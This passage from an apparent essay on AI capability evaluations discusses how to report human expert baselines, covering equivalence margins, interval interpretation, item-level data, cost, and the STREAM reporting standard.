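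| Equivalence margin | Five points, which the company fixed and justified before the test. |
| Dates | People in March 2026, the model in November 2026. |
| Item-level data | A file showing whether each anonymous participant and the model got each numbered item right. |

The model scores 76%, two points above the human average. The 90% interval for the difference, which accounts for the sampling of both people and items, runs from three points below the human average to seven above.

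The company can say that its model is at most five points worse than the average microbiologist of this kind on this kind of item, because the interval rules out a larger deficit. It can't claim that the model outperforms microbiologists, because the interval includes zero. It also can't claim equality within five points, because the model could be seven points better.

If the company had used the same test to argue that its model was safely below expert level, this result would count against that claim. The company should therefore state the margin and the direction of the claim in its plan, before it sees any scores.

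The item-level file lets other researchers recalculate the interval, look for faulty items and compare later models on the same questions. It doesn't have to contain the questions, so a developer can publish it even when the test is secret or the content is hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing other sensitive details to an independent organization, which then confirms in the report that it has reviewed them.

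### The cost of expert baselines

Expert time is expensive. In STREAM's example, 15 experts receive $200 an hour for up to eight hours each, which comes to at most $24,000 before bonuses. At the same rate, the 40 microbiologists would cost about $33,000, which a large AI company can easily afford but many academic groups can't. If each item took four hours, as a FrontierMath problem might, the same design would cost $1.6 million.

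Most of that money goes on collecting the answers. After that, listing 40 scores or stating when people took the test costs almost nothing. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to avoid unnecessary work, and found that a few sentences are enough to meet many of its criteria. Cost is therefore a poor reason to accept a badly described study, though it is a good reason to accept a small one.

A more serious worry is that strict rules could lead developers to publish no human baseline. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out the baseline and still get full credit if it explains in some detail why the cost was too high and justifies another point of comparison. It could, for example, ask a panel of experts which scores would be concerning. That is cheaper, but it measures what the experts expect rather than what they can do. The developer could also compare its model with a stronger one, but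 McCaslin and colleagues warn that a series of such comparisons can hide how capable all the models have become.

Baselines were often missing even without strict reporting rules. About half of the visual benchmark reports had none, and Google DeepMind's report left out expert scores that others had already published. Neither Reed and colleagues nor Reuel and colleagues tested whether stricter rules make developers more likely to omit baselines. Such rules do give developers an incentive to omit them, though, because reporting a weak baseline gives critics something specific to attack.

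STREAM reduces that incentive by grading only the reporting. A baseline from nine people can get full credit if the report describes it properly. A rule that demanded 40 experts would exclude useful evidence, such as the results of SimpleBench's nine participants.

The requirements could also depend on the claim. A developer that publishes only its model's score would need no human baseline. If it calls the model "expert-level", or argues that the model is safe because it scores below experts, it should report everything on the list. Developers could share the cost of one well-documented baseline and use it for many models, as long as every model gets the same items in the same format and the report states when the human data were collected.
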